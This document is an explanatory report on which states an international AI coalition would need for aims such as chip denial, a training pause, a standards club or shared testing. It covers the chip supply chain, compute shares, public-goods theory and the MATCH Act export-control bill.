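# Which states an AI coalition needs, depending on its goal

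## Which states hold the things an AI coalition might need?

An artificial intelligence (AI) coalition is a group of some, but not all, states that act together on AI under a treaty, a declaration or aligned national rules. Governments and researchers have proposed such coalitions for several purposes, and a state's importance depends on the purpose. The Netherlands trains none of the world's leading AI models, but it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A coalition that wants to keep those chips from a rival will struggle if ASML is free to sell its machines there. Such plans are usually aimed at China. But when the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposed an international halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans, it treated both China and the United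 States as necessary participants.

Sorting out who belongs in which coalition takes some knowledge of how an AI model comes into being, because different states hold different steps.

### From chip design to chatbot

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of text, images and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, and use "compute" to mean the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Ordinary processors are too slow for this work, so developers use large numbers of specialised AI chips. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was reportedly trained on 25,000 chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Projects have since grown to hundreds of thousands of chips.

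Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia spend a year or longer designing a chip. They decide what it should do, work out its circuits in specialised software and produce files that describe its physical layout. Most design firms own no factory, so they send the files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

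Inside the plant, machines coat a disc of very pure silicon with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the disc with ultraviolet light, and other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The plant uses hundreds of such steps to build up layers of transistors and wiring. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML's machines can use, and ASML depends on optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Large suppliers of the equipment that deposits, etches, polishes and inspects the layers include Applied Materials and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

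A fast processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips beside the processor, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it, and TSMC then joins memory and processor in a single package. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research institute that gathers data on AI, describes this memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together bought over 90 percent of the memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, by value, in 2025.

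The main chokepoints in the chip supply chain are TSMC's fabrication, the three memory makers' production and ASML's EUV machines. So few firms can perform these stages that the states governing those firms can cut off supply.

Finished chips go into servers, and data centres hold thousands of these servers. A single AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven. Developers train their models in data centres and then sell access over the internet, so users receive answers while the model stays in the data centre. Some developers instead publish the trained model, called an open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can run anywhere.

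### The roles and the states that fill them

A host state is a state with large AI data centres on its territory, whoever owns or rents them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate how much compute each country has received since 2022. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI compares developers by combining many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level that American models have already reached. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings of what Europe, Japan and South Korea can still do for themselves, compares countries more crudely, by their number of notable models.

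| Role | States that fill it | Firms and latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, increasingly China | Nvidia designed over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025; Huawei designed about 6% of AI chips, by number, in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Lithography | Netherlands, with German optics | ASML is the only maker of EUV machines |
| Other tools and materials | Japan, United States | Tokyo Electron; Applied Materials, KLA |
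| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron |
| Host states | United States 72%, China about 10%, all others about 18% | Shares of AI compute supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) |
| Frontier developers | United States, then China | Chinese models trail by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 (Epoch AI) |
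| Notable models in 2025 | United States 59, China 35, South Korea 8 | South Korean ministry figures (Brookings) |
| Largest markets | United States, European Union, China | The three largest economies |
| Public testing of models | United States, United Kingdom | Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada also have institutes |

China is in the first row because it has a chip design industry, but that industry does not yet supply computing power on anything like the American scale. Huawei is shipping more chips, though weaker ones, and Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

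### Who hosts the compute, and who uses it

The American share is the most secure number in the table because quite different methods give similar figures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted large computing clusters instead of shipments, and put the American share of the world's advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. The share also seems to be rising. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter relaying Epoch AI's shipment data, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

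China's share is much harder to measure. In the same shipment data, China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports an older tally of clusters that puts China at 14 to 15 percent and the European Union under 5. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used cluster data from Epoch AI, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

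ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips Chinese firms use abroad. Two independent methods gave similar totals, one adding up every source of chips and the other working backwards from what Chinese models need, but the newsletter claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. On these numbers, China could hold a tenth of the world's compute or use a sixth of it, depending partly on whether one counts chips by location or by user.

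*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the older cluster tally, cautions that a system's location does not settle who uses it, because many systems are available through cloud services. Chinese companies legally rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that by the end of 2026 about 24 percent of China's compute will come from data centres abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia, according to *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a report on the Brazilian news site iG. If that is roughly right, close to a fifth of the compute available to China would be in Southeast Asia, much of it in Malaysia. The institute calls such use hard to measure, since cloud providers rarely disclose their customers.

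Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, regardless of where the machines were located. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A single training run can therefore involve one state that hosts the machines, another where their owner is based and a third where the developer is based.

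### How far apart the developers are

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, in data that run to about the end of 2025. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four months to 14. Part of that variation comes from how the lag is measured. Developers release models at intervals, and scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the next American model above it or the next one below. About half a year is a fair summary of the lag, and a claim that it has shrunk by a month or two means little.

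The Institute for Progress used a different method and reached a similar figure, about six and a half months. According to *United States vs China*, a market commentary (Heffernan, 2026), the institute reasoned that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which alone would imply a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If this is right, the gap depends on both chips and how well American firms guard access to their models.

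The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports another widely quoted figure, that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the scores were 1,503 and 1,464. Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so the percentage has no real meaning, but the 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That is a narrow lead among people asking everyday questions, and the lead on difficult work could be wider. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, found it well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

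For coalitions, the lag in months is the more useful measure because it gives a rough idea of how soon a second country could do what the first can do today. Open-weight models shorten the wait for other countries, since a state that trains no models can still run them if it has the chips. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

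Few states other than the United States and China have strong AI developers. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, which Brookings judged a striking result for its resources, but they do not match the best American or Chinese systems. France has Mistral, which increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

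### What belongs to firms, and what their governments can do

Governments hold two of the roles in the table directly. They set the terms on which products may enter their markets, and Brookings observes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. Governments also run the public testing institutes. Of these, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute have the clearest public record of testing frontier models.

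Firms hold nearly everything else, and a firm's nationality does not always show who can give it orders. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies supply and which ones are produced on its soil. Swiss companies supply nine elements, and one element is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, and four are produced in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link is enough to establish government control. TSMC, for example, has its headquarters and most of its plants in Taiwan, but it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, where other governments will have some say over what happens inside them.

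A home government's strongest tool is the export licence. In June 2026 a US directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. The United States can also apply its export controls to foreign companies, because its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, including some chipmaking equipment. No other state has comparable control over the whole supply chain, although the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese authorities can license or refuse exports from their own territory.

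A state that hosts a data centre grants it land, permits and electricity, and can inspect it or shut it down. But the host cannot make the chips inside, so it depends on the supplier's government to allow further shipments. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has access to 36,000 advanced processors in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by NDTV. Malaysia governs the site, China governs the customer, and the United States decides which chips may go there. The United States has recently tightened its control. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports new licensing requirements for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Subsidiaries of American firms are exempt, so Microsoft and Google can keep equipping their Malaysian data centres without the new licence.

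## How can one tell which states a given aim requires?

A coalition needs a state if its aim would fail without that state, even when the remaining members respond as well as they can. Knowing who makes chips and who hosts data centres is not enough to determine this.

A state is a necessary member if the coalition cannot achieve its aim without that state, whoever else joins. A sufficient coalition can achieve the aim without anyone else, and it is minimal if it would fail after losing any one member. Two states are substitute members when the coalition needs one of them but not both. A holdout is a state that stays out or delays joining, even though its joining would help.

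Game theorists who study voting use the same ideas. They call a group that can carry a decision a winning coalition, and a player without whom no group can win a veto player. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes the UN Security Council's rule for approving peacekeeping missions. At least nine of the 15 members must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members may vote against. Leaving abstentions aside, each permanent member is a veto player, while the ten elected members are interchangeable. Any four of the ten can supply the remaining votes, which gives 210 minimal coalitions, all containing the five permanent members.

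For aims such as keeping chips from a rival or halting AI training, one has to work out which states are needed by looking at how the aim succeeds or fails, because no charter sets a voting rule for them.

### How contributions combine

Economists met this problem when studying public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described other possibilities. In one, each resident of a low-lying island builds the dyke along his own shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the smallest contribution determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. For example, American researchers developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world could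 then use them.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, wrote the island's rule as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the contribution of resident i and X is the protection everyone receives. For the cases in between, he used a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. This gives the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Weights that fall gradually describe a task in which smaller contributions count for more, but the smallest does not determine the result alone.

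The island example is flawed because, as Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, a nervous resident can build a dyke around his own land. Suppose two people split a square island down the middle. Each has a coast two sides long, and one of them can add a third length along the boundary. Together they then build five lengths of dyke where four would have been enough, but the nervous resident no longer depends on his neighbour. The test therefore has to let the remaining members respond. A state that looks like a weak link is not a necessary member if the others can protect themselves without it and are willing to do what that takes.

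In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) extended the classification to five kinds of global task. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced his scheme and applied it to AI.

| Type of task | What success depends on | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
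| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Climate change mitigation | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers and cars | No, but enough states must take part |

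An aggregate effort can succeed without small states. A review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples of countries that could ignore climate policy without defeating it. But in disease eradication, a country of any size can undo the work of all the others if the disease survives there.

### Who would gain by joining

A coalition may need a state that doesn't want to join. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling used the letter k for the smallest number of people who would gain by cooperating even if nobody else did. Suppose that each state that contributes gives up 10, and that each contribution is worth 3 to every state. A lone contributor receives only 3. If three states contribute, each receives 9 and still loses. If four contribute, each receives 12 and gains, so k is four. States outside the group also receive 12, without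 giving up anything.

A set of states that can gain in this way is a k-group. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used the idea against the view, developed in the early 1970s, that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. According to Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, that theory treated free trade as a public good that could be supplied only if power was distributed as in a "privileged group", where at least one member gains enough to supply the good whatever the others do. Snidal's models showed that states could be better off collectively after the dominant state declined than at its peak.

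*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the great powers may be a privileged group for some parts of AI safety, meaning that one of them might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit and still make other countries safer. But the paper warns that great powers acting separately could intensify a race between them.

A k-group can gain a lot by acting alone and still fall far short of its aim. The United States was a k-group of one for protecting the ozone layer, but it was nowhere near a sufficient coalition. Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency of what would happen if only the United States cut its ozone-destroying chemicals as the Montreal Protocol required. The benefits to the United States would be 65 times the cost, but the world would still lose 49 percent of its ozone by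 2100, compared with 50 percent with no controls and 1.2 percent under the full treaty.

The type of task also affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Theory predicts the least free riding in weakest-link tasks, such as maintaining the island's dykes, where a resident who skimps on his own dyke floods himself along with everyone else. It predicts the most in best-shot tasks. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions with volunteers and found strong support for them.

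A coalition that needs every state can be easier to complete when the last one to join also benefits, as smallpox eradication shows. As long as the disease survived anywhere, countries that had eliminated it at home still had to vaccinate. By eliminating it too, the last infected country could end that expense for itself and the others. Barrett estimates that eradication saved about $1.35 billion a year, for about $100 million in one-time international assistance.

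Fishing agreements give states a reason to stay out, because the better a treaty protects Atlantic tuna, the more an outside fleet can catch. An AI pause, meaning an agreed halt to training above a stated limit of compute or capability, seems to create a similar incentive. It might need nearly every capable state, and the last one outside would be the only one free to train above the limit.

### How four AI aims succeed or fail

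Denial means keeping advanced chips, the machines that make them, or rented computing from a state outside the coalition. The target needs only one open route, so the coalition needs at least one state that can close each route. If a chip passes through a designer in one country and a factory in another, either government may be able to stop the sale. In Hirshleifer's terms, closing one route is a best-shot task, and closing all of them is a weakest-link task.

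No coalition can achieve its aim if there is a route around it that no government controls. Health officials abandoned their attempt to eradicate yellow fever after learning that monkeys in the border regions of Brazil also carried the disease, because no agreement among states could stop the monkeys from carrying it. Likewise, denying supplies to a target won't work if the target can make everything it needs at home.

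A pause on training AI models above a set limit requires every state that could break it, because one defection is enough to end it. States without the chips or the skill to train such a model can stay out for now.

A standards club is a group of states that allows only AI products or firms that meet its safety rules into its market. It works when the members' combined market is large enough that developers would rather comply than lose the customers. One precedent is a 1970s treaty that required oil tankers to carry oil and ballast water in separate tanks and let ports turn away ships that did not. Barrett argues that once enough ports enforce such a rule, owners will build nearly all their tankers to meet it. By November 2003, the parties to the treaty accounted for almost 97 percent of the world's tonnage. Neither his account nor the theory gives a general figure for how many ports are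 enough.

Shared testing needs one competent tester with access to the model. More testers may catch mistakes or add expertise, but they can all use the first tester's results if those are good. Access matters as much as skill, since even an excellent institute can do little with a closed model if the developer won't give it access.

Published work supports some of these comparisons more directly than others. AI Impacts treated holding back in an AI race as mutual restraint, and the technical work of making advanced AI safe as a single best effort, at least where no race interferes. Barrett classified tanker and car standards as coordination. Other parts of the analysis are inferences from the theory: the route-by-route analysis of denial, the use of market share to measure a standards club, and the extension of single-best-effort reasoning to public testing.

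### A worked example with six states

Suppose there are six states, with the roles and market shares in the table. B is the target of denial. It designs no chips, but with C's machines it could build a factory and copy A's designs. D's foundry will not make copied designs and already has all the machines it needs. F must keep buying new chips to stay in business.

| State | What it does | Market share | Place in denial | Place in a pause |
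|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Designs chips, trains models | 35% | Substitute for D | Necessary |
| B | Trains models | 20% | Target | Necessary |
| C | Makes lithography machines | 5% | Necessary | Not needed |
| D | Fabricates chips | 5% | Substitute for A | Not needed |
| E | Buys AI products | 30% | Not needed | Not needed |
| F | Hosts data centres using chips from A and D | 5% | Not needed | Necessary if its chips exceed the limit |

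B can get computing power in three ways. It can buy chips designed in A and made in D, which either state can prevent. It can buy lithography machines, which only C can prevent. Or it can rent computing in F. F can refuse, and A or D can stop the rental by threatening to withhold F's next shipment of chips.

Let a, c, d and f equal 1 if the corresponding state acts against B and 0 if it does not. Denial succeeds when

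min{ max(a, d), c, max(a, d, f) } = 1.

The third term is always at least as large as the first, so closing the route for finished chips also closes the rental route. The minimal coalitions are C with A and C with D. F is not needed because it depends on its suppliers. If F cared more about B's rent than about new chips, the threat would fail and F would be needed too.

The pause requires a different set of states. It can fail if A, B or F stays out, because A and B already train advanced models and F has enough chips installed for someone to train one there. C and D can slow the spread of chips to other countries, but they cannot take away what A, B and F already have. A threat to stop deliveries is also weaker than under denial, because F can break the pause with a single large training run on the chips it already has.

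For the standards club, suppose that developers comply once the members hold at least 50 percent of the market. There are four minimal coalitions:

- A and E, with 65 percent
- A and B, with 55 percent
- B and E, with 50 percent
- A, C, D and F, with 50 percent

No state appears in all four, so the club has no necessary member. C, which denial requires, matters here only as one of three small markets that together can replace B or E in a club with A. But this result depends on how much of the market compliance requires. If it required 70 percent, A would become necessary, because the other five states hold only 65 percent.

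The last two coalitions have no member in common, so two rival coalitions could each reach the threshold with different rules. A developer could then face two sets of requirements, or build a separate product for each market. Barrett describes something similar in television, where Europe and North America settled on different standards.

Testing depends on facts that are not in the table. If A and E both had capable institutes, and A's developers gave both access, either institute could test A's models. Neither could test a closed model from B unless B's developers gave it access.

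### When the list of members changes

If a necessary state is unwilling to join, other states can pressure it or pay it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders, and after 1990 they also compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. By the time of Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the treaty's fund had raised $1.6 billion. The economist William Nordhaus similarly proposed a climate club whose members would put tariffs on outsiders' goods. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that states without certified rules for frontier AI should be unable to import advanced chips.

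Pressure of this kind works only if the holdout cannot easily go elsewhere. The Atlantic tuna commission imposed trade restrictions on uncooperative states with limited effect. Barrett attributes this to the commission's size, since it had roughly 35 members and those states could still trade in a very large market outside it. A supplier with no competitor has much more leverage. If D in the example could not keep its machines running without C's engineers, C could demand that D turn B away. C alone would then be enough for denial, and D would follow the policy without joining the coalition.

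The list of required states can change even if nobody applies pressure. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia's ratification. In the six-state example, if B learned to design its own chips, D could make them without A's help. A could then no longer take D's place, so denial would require both C and D. If B later learned to build lithography machines and make its own chips, no coalition could cut off its supply. A pause becomes harder as more states acquire enough chips to break it. If D supplied E with a large enough data centre, the pause would need E as well.

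Some states matter because others may not accept decisions made without them. The task force reports frequent doubts about the legitimacy of Security Council decisions because voting power is so uneven. Yet the same arrangement helps peacekeeping get done, since the permanent members control the decision and pay a larger share of the cost. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) would put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and give people more information and a larger say, partly to build public trust. Blomquist and colleagues see a tension between AI safety's need for broad cooperation and the need to keep the leading developers, and the states with the most power over them, accountable for safety.

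The test can account for part of this concern. If F would respect a pause only when its neighbours had helped write it, the coalition needs those neighbours even if they own no chips. If their absence would not change what any other state does, the coalition does not need them under this test. They may still have a good claim to a seat because the decision affects them, but the test does not measure fairness.

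## Who must join to keep advanced chips from a country outside?

Nearly every current attempt to deny a country advanced chips targets China. The United States must join because it has some control over every way China can get advanced computing power. The Netherlands and Japan must join too, unless American law can bind their companies without their governments' consent. As of late 2026, the Dutch government and the US Congress are arguing over that question.

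### Five routes to computing power

China can buy advanced chips, smuggle them through other countries, or rent them in data centres abroad. It can also make its own, by buying machines and by keeping the ones it already owns working.

The number of states a coalition needs to block a route to advanced chips depends on whether those states' firms work together or compete. Nvidia designs chips that TSMC makes, so the coalition needs only the American or the Taiwanese government, since either can stop the sale. Memory chips are sold by competing firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and a Chinese chip firm needs only one willing seller. Both governments therefore have to block sales, unless one can give orders to the other's firms.

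| Route | States that can block it | Can one stand in for another? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished American chips | United States, Taiwan | Yes |
| Chinese designs made in a foreign foundry | Taiwan, United States | Yes, if the foundry depends on American technology |
| Memory for Chinese chips | South Korea, United States | No, their firms compete |
| ASML's lithography machines | Netherlands, Germany, United States | Yes, in principle |
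| Etching and deposition machines | United States, Japan | No, their firms compete |
| Servicing and spare parts | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Only if China cannot do the refused work itself |
| Smuggled chips | Transit states, United States | American licences and tracking can do part of the transit states' work |
| Rented chips | Host states, United States | Partly, if the host needs more American chips |

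The United States appears in every row, partly because of its own firms and partly because of the foreign direct product rule.

A coalition can concentrate on the kind of chipmaking machine that China finds hardest to replace, because a plant needs lithography, etching, deposition and inspection machines and stops if any one kind is missing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, although Chinese firms could not quickly build enough of them. Lithography is the better target. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that China has no domestic equivalent of its imported lithography machines for volume production.

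South Korea may matter as much as the Netherlands, though it gets less attention. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, assuming China gets no foreign memory. In December 2024 the United States added export controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended its jurisdiction over goods made abroad, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

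The American government has kept part of the first route open. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

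### Why 90 percent of the market can be too little

A coalition can control 90 percent of the supply of a product and still fail to keep it from a target country. Suppose the world makes 100 machines a year, 90 in member states and 10 outside, and the target needs 8, which it buys from members. If the members stop selling to it, the target can buy 8 from the outside producers instead. Those producers' former customers then buy the 8 machines that the members would have sold to the target. The members still sell 90 machines, and the target still gets its 8, perhaps at a higher price.

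Let d be the number of machines the target needs and s the number made outside the coalition, including any that the target makes itself. The smallest shortage that the coalition can be sure of causing is

max(0, d − s).

With d = 8 and s = 10, the shortage is zero. If a state that makes 6 of the outsiders' 10 machines joins, s falls to 4 and the target is at least 4 machines short, as long as the remaining outsiders do not expand production. Complete denial requires s to be zero. Denial needs almost the whole supply, while the standards club in the six-state example could work with half the market.

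The calculation assumes that outside machines are as good as the members' machines. If they are worse, the target loses something by switching even when it can buy as many as it wants.

For EUV machines, s is zero because ASML is the only maker. For chipmaking tools as a whole, s is growing inside China, and adding members to the coalition cannot reverse that growth. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which opposes the latest American proposals, cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Chinese toolmakers supplied less than 10 percent of their home market in 2021 and more than 25 percent in 2026.

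### Three governments on one route

An ASML machine depends on at least three countries. Germany could refuse to let Carl Zeiss's optics go into machines for China. The Netherlands could refuse an export licence, and the United States could attach conditions to the components that American firms supply. If any one of them acts and ASML complies, China does not get the machine.

Bringing all three into a coalition therefore closes no more routes than bringing in one, but it makes the closure more durable, because the route stays closed if one government changes its policy.

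How far the three can substitute for one another depends on the law. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, recounts a case from Donald Trump's first term, when a Chinese customer was due to receive an EUV machine. American rules covered foreign goods only above a certain share of American content, and the machine fell below it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. The Netherlands was a necessary member at that point because the United States could persuade the Dutch to block the sale but had no legal means of blocking it itself.

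The United States has since given itself more power to act alone. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. A bill that a House committee approved in April 2026 would go further. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), American rules would apply to a foreign machine if it contained any controlled American content, or any chip that American technology, software or equipment had presumably helped to design or make. That would cover almost every advanced machine.

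Japan has no substitute for EUV machines to offer China, but Nikon competes with ASML in deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. These older machines print coarser patterns through a layer of liquid, but chipmakers can still make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. If the Netherlands stopped all sales of DUV immersion machines and Japan did not, Nikon could take some of ASML's customers. A coalition that wants to deny China these machines therefore needs both countries, or a way of binding both companies.

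### The allies' controls and the servicing gap

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). It acted before its allies, expecting them to follow. The Dutch had kept EUV machines from China since 2019, and in 2023 they extended their restrictions to the best DUV machines. Japan also tightened its controls that year. Each government used its own export law and decided for itself how far to go.

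Allied controls sometimes replaced American ones. In September 2024, according to Amuse on X, ASML told shareholders that it would need Dutch instead of American export licences for two models of DUV lithography machines, because the Netherlands had updated its rules. The United States had controlled the two models first and left the licensing to the Dutch once they were willing to take it on.

In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. By one estimate, Chinese plants have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A supplier that joins late cannot take back the machines it has already delivered, even if it refuses new orders.

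Figures for ASML's dependence on China differ partly because some count only machine sales and others count all revenue. China made up 29.1 percent of ASML's total net sales in 2025, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The company expects about 20 percent in 2026, which is consistent with the 19 percent that the Hindustan Times article reports for the first nine months.

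The machines also need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' plants to calibrate tools, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. American law bars KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from doing this work in China's advanced plants, but ChinaTalk reports that Dutch and Japanese law lets ASML and Tokyo Electron continue, even on machines they could no longer sell there.

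China gets useful but limited results from these machines. SMIC, its largest chip manufacturer, uses them to make processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, so SMIC must process twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. An analyst at Bernstein thinks Chinese firms cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. A ban on new machines would limit the growth of this production. To reduce current production, the coalition would also have to stop the servicing of machines China already has.

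### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to make allied controls as strict as American ones. It would first direct US officials to negotiate with countries that supply chipmaking equipment, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If those countries did not match US controls in time, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. FDD Action, a campaign group that endorses the bill, describes its aim as closing "the allied gap" (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026).

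As introduced, the bill banned sales of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China and placed much wider restrictions on the plants of five named Chinese firms, including SMIC and Huawei. The sponsors soon dropped a separate ban on one type of etching machine. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, by 36 votes to 8, leaves the list of machines and plants to a yearly government review. The review could also list components such as optics, lasers and light sources. If it listed optics, Germany would probably count as a supplier country and face the same deadline as the Netherlands.

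| | Senate version | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| When US controls follow | An ally has not aligned, diplomacy has run its course and more delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that every supplier country has aligned |

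The House text would also let officials lift the American controls on an allied country's exports if that country adopts equivalent ones. Officials would have to restore the American controls if the country later weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

The Dutch government has campaigned against the bill for months. On a visit to Beijing in November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said the Netherlands aimed to prevent it from passing. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop it, and Germany has objected.

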